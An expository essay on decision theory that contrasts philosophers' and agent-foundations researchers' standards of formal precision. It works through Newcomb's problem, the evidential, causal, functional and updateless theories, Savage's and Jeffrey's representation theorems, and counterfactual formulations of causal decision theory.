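# Standards of formal precision in philosophical decision theory and in agent-foundations mathematics

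## Two communities and their tests of a precise theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Academic philosophers have built formal theories of rational choice for most of a century. A younger community works on agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised artificial agents. Much of that research began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and on the online forum LessWrong. Its central problem is that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe such an agent as just another physical system, made of parts and smaller than the environment it has to model.

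Both communities write down formulas, and each has complained that the other's are underspecified. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call the theory most academic decision theorists prefer underspecified. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, complains that MIRI never explains how to compute the probabilities its rival theory requires. Both complaints have some merit, but they rest on different ideas of what a precise theory is. Explaining the difference requires some vocabulary and one famous puzzle.

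### Beliefs, values and expected utility

A decision problem specifies the acts open to an agent, her beliefs, and the values she puts on the outcomes, though the two communities disagree about what else it must contain. A probability function represents her beliefs by assigning each proposition a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true must equal the sum of their probabilities. Philosophers call an agent's own probabilities her credences. A utility function represents her values by assigning higher numbers to outcomes she wants more.

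The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are if she performs the act. In symbols, where A is the act and the S's are the possible states of the world,

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \text{ if } A) \times U(A \text{ and } S_i).$$

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has not, since she would have had more fun. Failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has not. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and 20 per cent if she does not. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Whether she passes or fails, she would prefer not to have studied, but she should still study because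 it raises her chance of passing.

Nobody disputes this case. Studying is evidence that she will pass because it helps to cause her to pass, so the formula gives the same answer whether its "if" means "given the news that" or "as a result of her doing". The "if" stands for an operation that decision theorists call supposition, which turns an agent's beliefs into beliefs about how things would be if she chose a given act.

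### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two readings of "if" lead to different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already forecast her choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box; otherwise it left the box empty. The agent knows all this and cares only about money, so a dollar can stand for a unit of utility.

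| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she weights each outcome by its probability given the news that she performs the act. One-boxing would be strong evidence of a full box, and two-boxing of an empty one:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

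One-boxing has a much higher evidential expected value than two-boxing. With these prizes, it remains higher for any predictor accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

Now suppose she asks only what her act would bring about. The predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before she arrived, and nothing she does can alter its contents. She has some credence p that the box is full, and p stays fixed whichever act she considers:

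- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing for any probability p that the opaque box is full. An agent who is 99 per cent sure the box is full therefore has the same reason to take both boxes as an agent who is 99 per cent sure it is empty.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who took one box nearly always left with a million. Defenders of two-boxing reply that those people were lucky to be offered a box with a million in it. Schwarz's textbook adds an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to get as much as possible. Whatever she has seen, she will advise taking both boxes, so the agent might as well do that without hearing from her. After more than fifty years there is no consensus. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*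 reports that 31 per cent of philosophers favoured one box and 39 per cent two in that year's survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory, 21 per cent favoured one box and 73 per cent two.

### Four theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on the agent's performing them. Richard Jeffrey gave it its standard form in 1965, and its simple version recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, and recommends taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces CDT to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's idea in print in 1978, and Brian Skyrms (1980) and Lewis (1981) then published their own versions.

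Functional decision theory (FDT) came from MIRI. According to Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of the mathematical function that her decision process computes. A good predictor has in effect worked out the value of that same function. So when the agent imagines choosing differently, she imagines a different prediction too, and her sums come to $990,000 and $11,000 again. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for EDT's value of one-boxing, a slip.)

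FDT and EDT give matching numbers in the first case, but they differ in a second standard case, where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Simple EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that the agent has the lesion. FDT, like CDT, recommends smoking if she enjoys it. FDT treats this case differently from one with a predictor because a lesion does not model anyone's reasoning.

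Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which is closely related to FDT and predates it, on LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy that looks best by her beliefs before any observation, where a policy is a rule assigning an act to each observation she might make. In one of Dai's examples, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who has already seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the toss, though, if the predictor is dependable, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Under UDT, she should therefore pay even after she has seen heads.

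### What philosophers ask

A philosopher judges whether one of these theories is precise by asking whether it gives a defined verdict for every set of beliefs and values, and what general principles support its rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that decision theory should address all possible decision problems, realistic or not, so a theory can't be defended by pointing out that nobody will ever meet Newcomb's predictor.

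The causal sum above is incomplete as stated, because its recommendation depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as Lewis noticed in 1981. The sum divided them into "box full" and "box empty" and held their probabilities fixed. Suppose we instead divide them into "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", with probabilities fixed at 0.99 and 0.01. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. The same formula now yields $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the recommendation has reversed even though the agent's situation has not changed. A causal theorist therefore needs either a rule for choosing the states or a formula that gives the same answer for every choice, and much of the technical literature on CDT is an attempt to supply one or the other.

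Philosophers want a decision rule to be supported by general principles as well as by intuitions about cases such as Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. The best-known support of this kind is a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. Schwarz would have liked such a theorem for FDT, though he calls it optional. He was more worried that FDT lacked an account of supposition.

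### What agent-foundations researchers ask

MIRI asks whether someone could write the theory as a program, given unlimited computing power, and what one could then prove about that program. A program is an algorithm, a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, written in a language that a computer can execute. Soares and Fallenstein want a process that takes a description of an environment, and of an agent within it, and identifies the best act available to that agent. They grant that nobody could run it. The model is chess, where a program that searches every line of play to the end would never finish on a real machine but still defines perfect play. According to MIRI (2015), a programmer who cannot say how to write a program even for an arbitrarily large computer is probably missing some of the concepts needed to write a practical one.

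The required proof must be carried out in a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference in a symbolic language, exact enough for a computer to check each step. A researcher may want to prove, for example, that a decision program cooperates with copies of itself, or that no efficient betting strategy can exploit the probabilities it assigns.

Philosophers and agent-foundations researchers can give very different weight to the same gap in EDT. The usual definition of conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the act, so it supplies no value for an act the agent is certain not to perform. To a philosopher this can look like a corner case with known repairs, but Soares and Fallenstein open their case against EDT with it. A deterministic program performs exactly one act, and a sufficiently accurate description of the program and its surroundings gives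 every other act probability zero, so EDT cannot evaluate any of the alternatives. Making the program uncertain about its own act fills the gap, but Soares and Fallenstein think the main problem is that the conditional probabilities can pick up correlations unrelated to the merits of the act. If a program would perform the best act only after cosmic rays had struck it, then performing that act is evidence that the program is damaged, and EDT may reject the act for that reason.

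A theory can pass the program test on paper by taking the hard part as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that their equation for EDT is also a step-by-step procedure: take a probability function and the agent's observations, compute the conditional expectation for each act, and perform the act with the highest. Philosophers generally treat the probability function as part of the problem, since a theory of choice need not also explain how to form beliefs, but someone building an agent has to supply it. FDT also needs an input that nobody knows how to supply, a map of what depends on the output of the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding a way to derive that map perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

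### Disagreement inside each community

Both communities have internal disagreements. Among philosophers, Arif Ahmed defends EDT against the majority, who favor causal decision theory. Isaac Levi rejected both theories in their usual forms because he held that an agent who is still deliberating has no credences about what she will do. Philosophers also disagree about the purpose of representation theorems. Some use them to define probability and utility, while others use them only to show that both can be measured.

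Agent-foundations researchers agree on little beyond the idea that an agent should think of herself as an algorithm. In Rob Bensinger's transcript *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), Scott Garrabrant says he partly believes an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, and Abram Demski says he has at times thought updatelessness doomed. FDT draws on Dai's work, but Dai does not endorse FDT's focus on causal-style graphs. A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, proposes to keep the community's practical recommendations but to explain them by something like cooperation with one's past self, outside decision theory proper. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* objects more bluntly to the whole program test, insisting that decision theories are about which choices are rational and that how to program an AI is a different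 subject. One reader called this restriction tendentious, and it does assume much of what is in dispute.

Bensinger guesses that, given ten distinct decision algorithms, people around MIRI would sort them into about eight decision theories and a philosopher would sort them into about two. To a philosopher, "CDT" names a family of algorithms that share a guiding idea, but a programmer would have to choose a specific member of that family to run.

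### Three meanings of "precise"

Part of the disagreement is about what "precise" means. People call a theory precise when it defines its verdicts exactly, when an algorithm could compute those verdicts, or when its rule follows from stated axioms. A theory can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

An exact rule can be uncomputable. One example is the rule "when offered a bet on whether a computer program will ever stop running, bet that it will if and only if it will". This rule fixes a correct bet for every program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can work out the answer in all cases. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", under which an agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. This rule is easy to program, but no plausible axioms about preference lead to it.

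Deriving a decision theory from axioms does not always settle which choice is rational. In 1999, James Joyce proved a representation theorem general enough to yield either CDT or EDT, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the expected utility formula. Someone who accepts all of Joyce's axioms still has to choose an interpretation before she can work out whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

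## What the axioms of Savage and Jeffrey establish

The student deciding whether to study for her exam began with probabilities and utilities and worked out which act to prefer. Representation theorems go in the opposite direction, from an agent's preferences to her probabilities and utilities, as Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) gives the best-known derivation in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Richard Jeffrey's system of 1965, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem, drops some of Savage's most awkward assumptions, but in it an agent's preferences determine her probabilities and utilities less fully.

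### Acts as functions

Savage introduces his framework with a cook who finds five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and here there are two, one for each condition of the egg. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so each row of this table is an act:

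| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The cook can choose only among these three rows, but Savage's axioms apply to preferences among all functions from states to consequences. With six consequences and two states, there are 36 such functions. A plan of any length also counts as a single act, so "Break the egg into the bowl, and make toast if it is rotten" is one row of a larger table.

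Savage's first postulate, P1, is that the person can rank all these acts. Given any two, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Her ranking is also transitive, so if she does not prefer f to g, and does not prefer g to h, then she does not prefer f to h. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires a complete ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in letting her leave some acts unranked, provided that she could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules. Savage considered allowing gaps, but guessed that this would make the theory much less powerful and only slightly more realistic.

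### The sure-thing principle

Savage describes a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Savage calls this the sure-thing principle, and his postulate P2 is a formal version of it. Suppose two acts have the same consequences outside some event B. Under P2, a person's preference between them depends only on their consequences within B, so it must stay the same if the consequences they share outside B are replaced by others that they also share.

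The economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous challenge to P2. Savage presents it as a lottery with 100 tickets, in which the person must choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then, as a separate problem, between Gambles 3 and 4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
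| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, because they would rather have a fortune for certain than run even a small risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people choose Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and Gamble 4 has a much larger prize. Together these choices violate P2. The gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so under P2 only tickets 1 to 11 should matter. On those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4.

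No utility function fits both choices either. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

$$0.11\,U(\$500{,}000) > 0.10\,U(\$2{,}500{,}000) + 0.01\,U(\$0),$$

and preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires the opposite inequality.

Savage made both of these choices himself when he first saw the problem. After studying the table, he switched to Gamble 3 and thought he had corrected an error. He compared it to that of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the difference seems small, then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. But Savage accepted that anyone who keeps both preferences after careful thought must abandon or modify the principle.

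### From bets to probabilities

Savage compares a person's probabilities for two events by offering her a prize and letting her choose which event the prize depends on. Suppose she has a brown egg and a white egg, and wins a dollar if the one she picks is good. If she picks the brown egg, she considers it at least as likely to be good as the white one. Savage also promises to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that the condition of the original eggs matters to her only because of the bet.

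This test needs three more postulates. Under P4, her choice of event does not depend on the prize, so she would pick the same egg if the prize were a penny. P5 requires only that she prefer at least one consequence to another, since otherwise no prize would be worth winning. Under P3, learning that an event has occurred never changes her preferences between consequences, unless she had considered the event virtually impossible.

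P3 has apparent counterexamples. Someone packing for a picnic may prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket, but change her mind on learning that there is no water nearby. Savage replies that the consequences are experiences, such as swimming with friends or sitting on a hot beach holding a useless racket, and not possessions such as a bathing suit. News about the location does not change how much she wants those experiences.

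Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, proves in detail that P1 to P5 yield a comparative probability, which is a ranking of events from least to most probable. No event ranks below the impossible event, and the certain event ranks strictly above it. The ranking is also additive, meaning that if G is incompatible with both E and F, then "E or G" is at least as probable as "F or G" exactly when E is at least as probable as F.

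P2 guarantees this. Suppose one bet pays $1 if E occurs, another pays $1 if F occurs, and neither pays anything if G occurs. Changing both to pay $1 if G occurs as well turns them into bets on "E or G" and "F or G". The two bets still pay the same as each other if G occurs, so by P2 the person's preference between them stays the same.

In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found rankings of finitely many events that obey all these rules but agree with no probability function. P6 excludes such rankings. It requires that, if a person prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events so improbable that changing either act's consequence on any one of them, even to something wonderful or terrible, would not reverse her preference. Savage suggests tossing a coin many times and treating each sequence of heads and tails as one event.

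The coin can then measure the person's probability that the brown egg is good. Suppose she considers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses equally probable. If she would rather bet on the egg than on any 921 of them, but would rather bet on any 922 of them than on the egg, her probability is between 921/1,024 and 922/1,024, or about 0.9. More tosses narrow the interval. Savage proves that exactly one probability function fits all her comparisons, and his proof works even if the sequences are only roughly equal in probability.

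### From gambles to utilities

Savage then measures utility by a method he took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The best consequence in the omelet table, a six-egg omelet, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, no omelet, gets 0. The cook then chooses between a five-egg omelet for certain and a gamble that yields a six-egg omelet with probability p and otherwise no omelet. She takes the gamble if p is close enough to 1 and refuses it if p is close enough to 0. She is indifferent at exactly one value of p, and that value, say 5/6, is her utility for a five-egg omelet.

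The method extends to whole acts. The person can replace each consequence of an act with a gamble between the best and worst consequences that she likes equally well, and the sure-thing principle ensures that she likes the new act as much as the old one. The new act amounts to a single gamble between the best and worst consequences. Its chance of yielding the best consequence is the sum of the original consequences' utilities, each multiplied by that consequence's probability, which is the expected utility of the original act. Since she prefers whichever gamble is more likely to yield the best consequence, she prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

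P7 extends this result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Under P7, if she likes f no better than any of the consequences that g might yield, she does not prefer f to g. Savage's theorem is that for anyone who satisfies all seven postulates there are a probability function P and a utility function U such that, when the number of states is finite or we can group them into finitely many events,

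$$f \text{ is at least as good as } g \iff \sum_s P(s)\,U(f(s)) \ge \sum_s P(s)\,U(g(s)).$$

Only one probability function fits the preferences. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. If U fits, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b. The cook's utilities of 0, 5/6 and 1 could equally be 0, 5 and 6. Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the postulates also imply an upper and a lower limit on utility.

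### The costs of Savage's framework

Savage compares consequences by comparing constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. Many constant acts are impossible. For example, one consequence in the omelet table is a five-egg omelet with a good egg destroyed. The corresponding constant act would have to destroy a good sixth egg even in the state where the sixth egg is rotten. The cook must rank this act against all the others, although she could never perform it and can hardly imagine it. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, reworked Savage's system to make its demands on the agent more realistic.

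Savage's formula also gives each state the same probability whichever act the person is considering. In the exam example, this leads to bad advice if the states are "pass" and "fail". In either state, the student would prefer not to have studied, so by P2 and P3 she should not study. The modeller has to choose states that do not depend on her act, such as "she would pass if she studied but fail if she did not". Savage does something similar for a cook who is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, adding a state for each possible answer. But describing the student's states requires some notion of what would happen if she acted differently, which Savage's axioms do not supply.

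Taken literally, the theory requires a person to choose one plan for her whole life, covering every possible state of the universe. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people could not even plan a picnic that way. They have to apply the theory to what he called small worlds, which leave out most distinctions between states. For example, a man choosing between a sedan and a convertible may treat each car as a consequence, although the convertible's value to him depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm.

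This simplification can produce the wrong probabilities. Savage shows that a person's preferences within a small world may satisfy all seven postulates even though the probability function that fits them differs from her real one. Suppose she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the only prize on offer is an umbrella, worth 3 to her if it rains and 1 if it stays dry. A bet on rain then has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and a bet on dry weather has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. She prefers an umbrella to nothing in any weather, so P3 holds, and if she can bet on enough coin tosses, the other postulates hold too. Yet anyone who treats the umbrella as a single consequence with a fixed value will infer from her bets that she gives rain a probability of 0.75.

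Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we assume that each consequence is equally valuable in every state. Savage doubted that people would often make mistakes like the one about the umbrella, but he could not find a usable test for when a small world is safe.

### Jeffrey's propositions and Bolker's theorem

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey represented acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, such as "I take the train", "it rains" and "I arrive late". The agent ranks them all by how much she would welcome learning that they were true, and she never has to consider an impossible constant act. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that the same ranking includes propositions about her own future credences.

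Jeffrey called the value of a proposition its desirability. If A and B cannot both be true and each has a positive probability, the desirability of "A or B" is their average, weighted by probability:

$$des(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,des(A) + P(B)\,des(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Applied to an act A and states S, this becomes

$$des(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\,des(A \text{ and } S_i),$$

which is the formula of evidential decision theory. The probabilities of the states may now vary with the act, so the student can keep "pass" and "fail" as her states and still get the advice to study.

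Bolker proved that preferences satisfying certain axioms fit this formula. The agent's ranking must be complete and transitive, as in Savage's system. Under the averaging axiom, when A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks strictly between them if she prefers A to B, and level with both if she is indifferent between them.

The impartiality axiom has a similar role to Savage's P4. Suppose A and B are incompatible and equally desirable, and C is a worse proposition incompatible with both. If A is more probable than B, then "A or C" is better than "B or C", because C lowers the average less. If an agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B are equally probable for her. Impartiality requires this test of equal probability to give the same result for every C that is incompatible with A and B and not exactly as desirable as they are.

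Without impartiality, averaging and some continuity assumptions still guarantee a numerical representation, which Bolker examined in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. He found it too general for decision theory, and it need not separate into a probability and a value.

Bolker's theorem also requires a continuity axiom and an unlimited supply of finer propositions, such as "I take the train and a coin lands heads". Every proposition except a contradiction must have a positive probability, so the theorem does not cover an agent who is certain that she will not take the car. Soares and Fallenstein criticize EDT for the same gap.

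Even with all these axioms, the agent's preferences do not fix a single probability function. Suppose a traveller gives equal probability to taking the train and taking the car. She thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time by train and 30 per cent by car. Arriving on time has a desirability of 2, and arriving late has −3, whichever way she travels. The desirability of taking the train is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5, and the desirability of taking the car is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.5. A second set of numbers fits the same preferences:

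| | Original numbers | Alternative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the train | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Probability of being on time, given the train | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability of being on time, given the car | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Overall probability of being on time | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Desirability of being on time | 2 | 3 |
| Desirability of being late | −3 | −2 |
| Desirability of taking the train | 1.5 | 2 |
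| Desirability of taking the car | −1.5 | −1.2 |

Both columns rank every combination of these propositions in the same order, but she expects to be on time under the original numbers and late under the alternative ones. The product of probability and desirability is the same in both columns. For the train, 0.5 × 1.5 and 0.375 × 2 both equal 0.75. As with the umbrella, her preferences reveal probability and value only in combination.

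In general, if P and des fit an agent's preferences, so do

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,(c\,des(X) + d), \qquad des'(X) = \frac{a\,des(X) + b}{c\,des(X) + d},$$

provided that ad − bc is positive, and that c des(X) + d is positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for a tautology. The traveller's alternative numbers come from a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = −1/6. If desirability had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0, since otherwise some proposition would get a negative probability, and the agent's probabilities would be unique after all. A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions this remedy and another, which is to treat judgements of comparative probability as basic alongside preferences. Joyce's theorem uses the second remedy.

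### What the theorems show about an agent

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems fail at both of the main purposes philosophers use them for. Some philosophers use the theorems to say what credences and utilities are. Others use them to argue that people ought to have probabilistic credences and maximise expected utility. Both groups need the probability and utility functions in the theorem to describe the agent's actual state of mind, but the theorem shows only that her preferences match those of someone who has those credences and utilities and maximises expected utility.

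In Meacham and Weisberg's main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, and knows how to do it, but still prefers the acts that keep her safe. The theorem assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe what he thinks or wants. One could object that no mind could be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem does not support.

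Lyle Zynda had raised the related problem in 2000 that the same preferences also fit beliefs that are not probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg give an example in which we replace each of an agent's probabilities p, other than 1, with f = 1/(1 − p) − 2. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers break the laws of probability, but we can recover her preferences exactly if we also change her rule of choice so that she weights each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2), which equals p, instead of by f. Savage's uniqueness result therefore excludes rival probability functions under the expected utility rule, but not rival kinds of belief combined with other rules.

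Zynda concluded that the only real facts about an agent's credences are those on which all such descriptions agree, such as which of two events she considers more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that, on this view, there would be no fact about whether she considers one event *much* more likely than another, or whether she is more confident of something than her neighbour is. Another response is that 0.9 and 8 may describe the same state of mind, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes an account of when two representations differ only in this way.

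The argument that people *ought* to maximise expected utility has a similar gap, as Alan Hájek also noted in 2008. Its premise is that we ought to satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem, anyone who satisfies them has the preferences of some expected utility maximiser. It does not follow that we ought to maximise our own expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man for whom drinking a glass of fine whisky has the highest expected utility, but who prefers to pour it down the sink. He satisfies the axioms as long as his preferences match those of some possible expected utility maximiser, such as a puritan.

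One could close the gap by assuming that the theorem's functions are accurate whenever they exist. If this is a claim about psychology, no evidence supports it, because real people do not satisfy the axioms. Experimenters have repeatedly found violations of P2 in problems like Allais's, and have also found intransitive preferences. If it is a definition, it makes the norm empty, because everyone who has utilities in the defined sense already maximises them.

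David Christensen instead proposed a further norm, that an agent who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer to stake a prize on B. This is more plausible, but it constrains only the order of her credences, so credences of 0 in A and 8 in B satisfy it as well as 0.5 and 0.9 do.

These objections do less damage to Savage's main use of his theorem. He treated the postulates like rules of logic, "to police my own decisions for consistency". He also reported that a serious critic of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms changed his mind on learning that parts of their system follow from the sure-thing principle. The theorem adds something to the postulates, though Meacham and Weisberg would call it superfluous because the postulates alone are enough to check decisions for consistency. Someone who accepts seven modest-looking postulates may not realise that they commit her to the preferences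 of an expected utility maximiser, and the theorem shows that they do.

Economists have another reason to value representation theorems. In *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, Dekel and Lipman (2010) argue that positive economic theory aims at prediction and understanding, and they judge such theorems by how well they serve those aims. A model can predict people's choices without describing their thoughts, but Meacham and Weisberg point to rivals of expected utility theory that predict better, judging by the experimental evidence.

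Easwaran would keep expected utility but reverse the derivation, taking probabilities and utilities as given and using them to work out what an agent ought to prefer. He starts from cases where one act is clearly better than another and extends them with a rule: if she ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C. Suppose X pays 3 if a fair coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, while Y pays 0 on heads and 2 on tails. Neither is better in both cases. But if she ought to be indifferent between acts that give the same prizes the same probabilities, she ought to be indifferent between Y and an act Z that pays 2 on heads and 0 on tails. X pays more than Z whichever way the coin lands, so she ought to prefer X to Z, and therefore X to Y.

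Easwaran proves that the preferences he derives are consistent, whereas Savage has to assume that his are. Easwaran's method also applies to gambles of infinite expected value, which Savage's bound on utility excludes. However, it leaves some pairs of acts unranked, and it requires probabilities and utilities as inputs rather than deriving them.

### Consistency without a procedure

The cook still does not know what to do with the sixth egg. Let a six-egg omelet be worth 6 to her, a five-egg omelet 5 and no omelet 0, and subtract 1 for washing a saucer and 0.5 for wasting a good egg. Her best act then depends on how probable she thinks it is that the egg is good:

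| Probability that the egg is good | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.55 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.65 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

A cook who breaks the egg into the bowl, one who uses the saucer and one who throws the egg away can all satisfy Savage's seven postulates, which constrain how each cook's preferences fit together. The theorem derives a cook's probabilities from preferences that already satisfy the postulates, so she cannot use it to calculate a preference she has not yet formed. Nor does it show how she formed the preferences she has. As Meacham and Weisberg say of Holmes, we can infer little about his actual decision-making algorithm from the existence of a representation.

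Savage deliberately left this process out. He pretended that thinking takes no time or effort, and suspected that formally treating calculation as another act to decide on would lead to an endless regress. The person in his theory also knows every logical consequence of what she believes, so she cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that a proof could settle, such as the ten-thousandth digit of π. Savage doubted that anyone could build a truly formal theory of such uncertainty.

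## How causal decision theory specifies the effects of an act

Savage's axioms don't specify what would happen if the student acted differently. Causal decision theorists have proposed several ways to specify this, each with its own formula for the utility of an act.

### Counterfactuals

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper first published in 1978, start from the thought that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Her answers have the form "If I were to do A, then O would happen". Philosophers call such a sentence a counterfactual and write it A □→ O. The utility of an act is then

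$$U(A) = \sum_O P(A \;\Box\!\!\to O)\,V(O),$$

where V(O) is the value she puts on the outcome O. Evidential decision theory has P(O | A) in the same place.

Stalnaker, who suggested this formula in a letter to Lewis, had already published an account of when a counterfactual is true. On his account, the counterfactual is true if, among the possible worlds (complete ways things might be) in which the agent does A, O happens in the one most similar to the actual world.

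The formula removes a difficulty about Newcomb's problem. With "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" as the states and their probabilities fixed at 0.99 and 0.01, the causal sum favoured one-boxing. But the probabilities of the counterfactuals can differ between acts. If the agent were to take one box, the prediction would be right only if the predictor had forecast one-boxing, which has some probability p. If she were to take both, it would be right only if the predictor had forecast two-boxing, which has probability 1 − p. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000 + p × $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more. The states "box full" and "box empty" give the same verdict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

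This calculation depends on reading the counterfactuals in a particular way. Suppose someone has taken both boxes and won $1,000 from a perfect predictor. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that many of us can hear "If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would be a millionaire" as true. We can also hear "If you had taken one box, it would still have been empty" as true. Accepting the first sentence requires reasoning backwards from the choice to its causes, so philosophers call it a backtracking counterfactual. Causal decision theorists exclude backtracking and hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever it influences.

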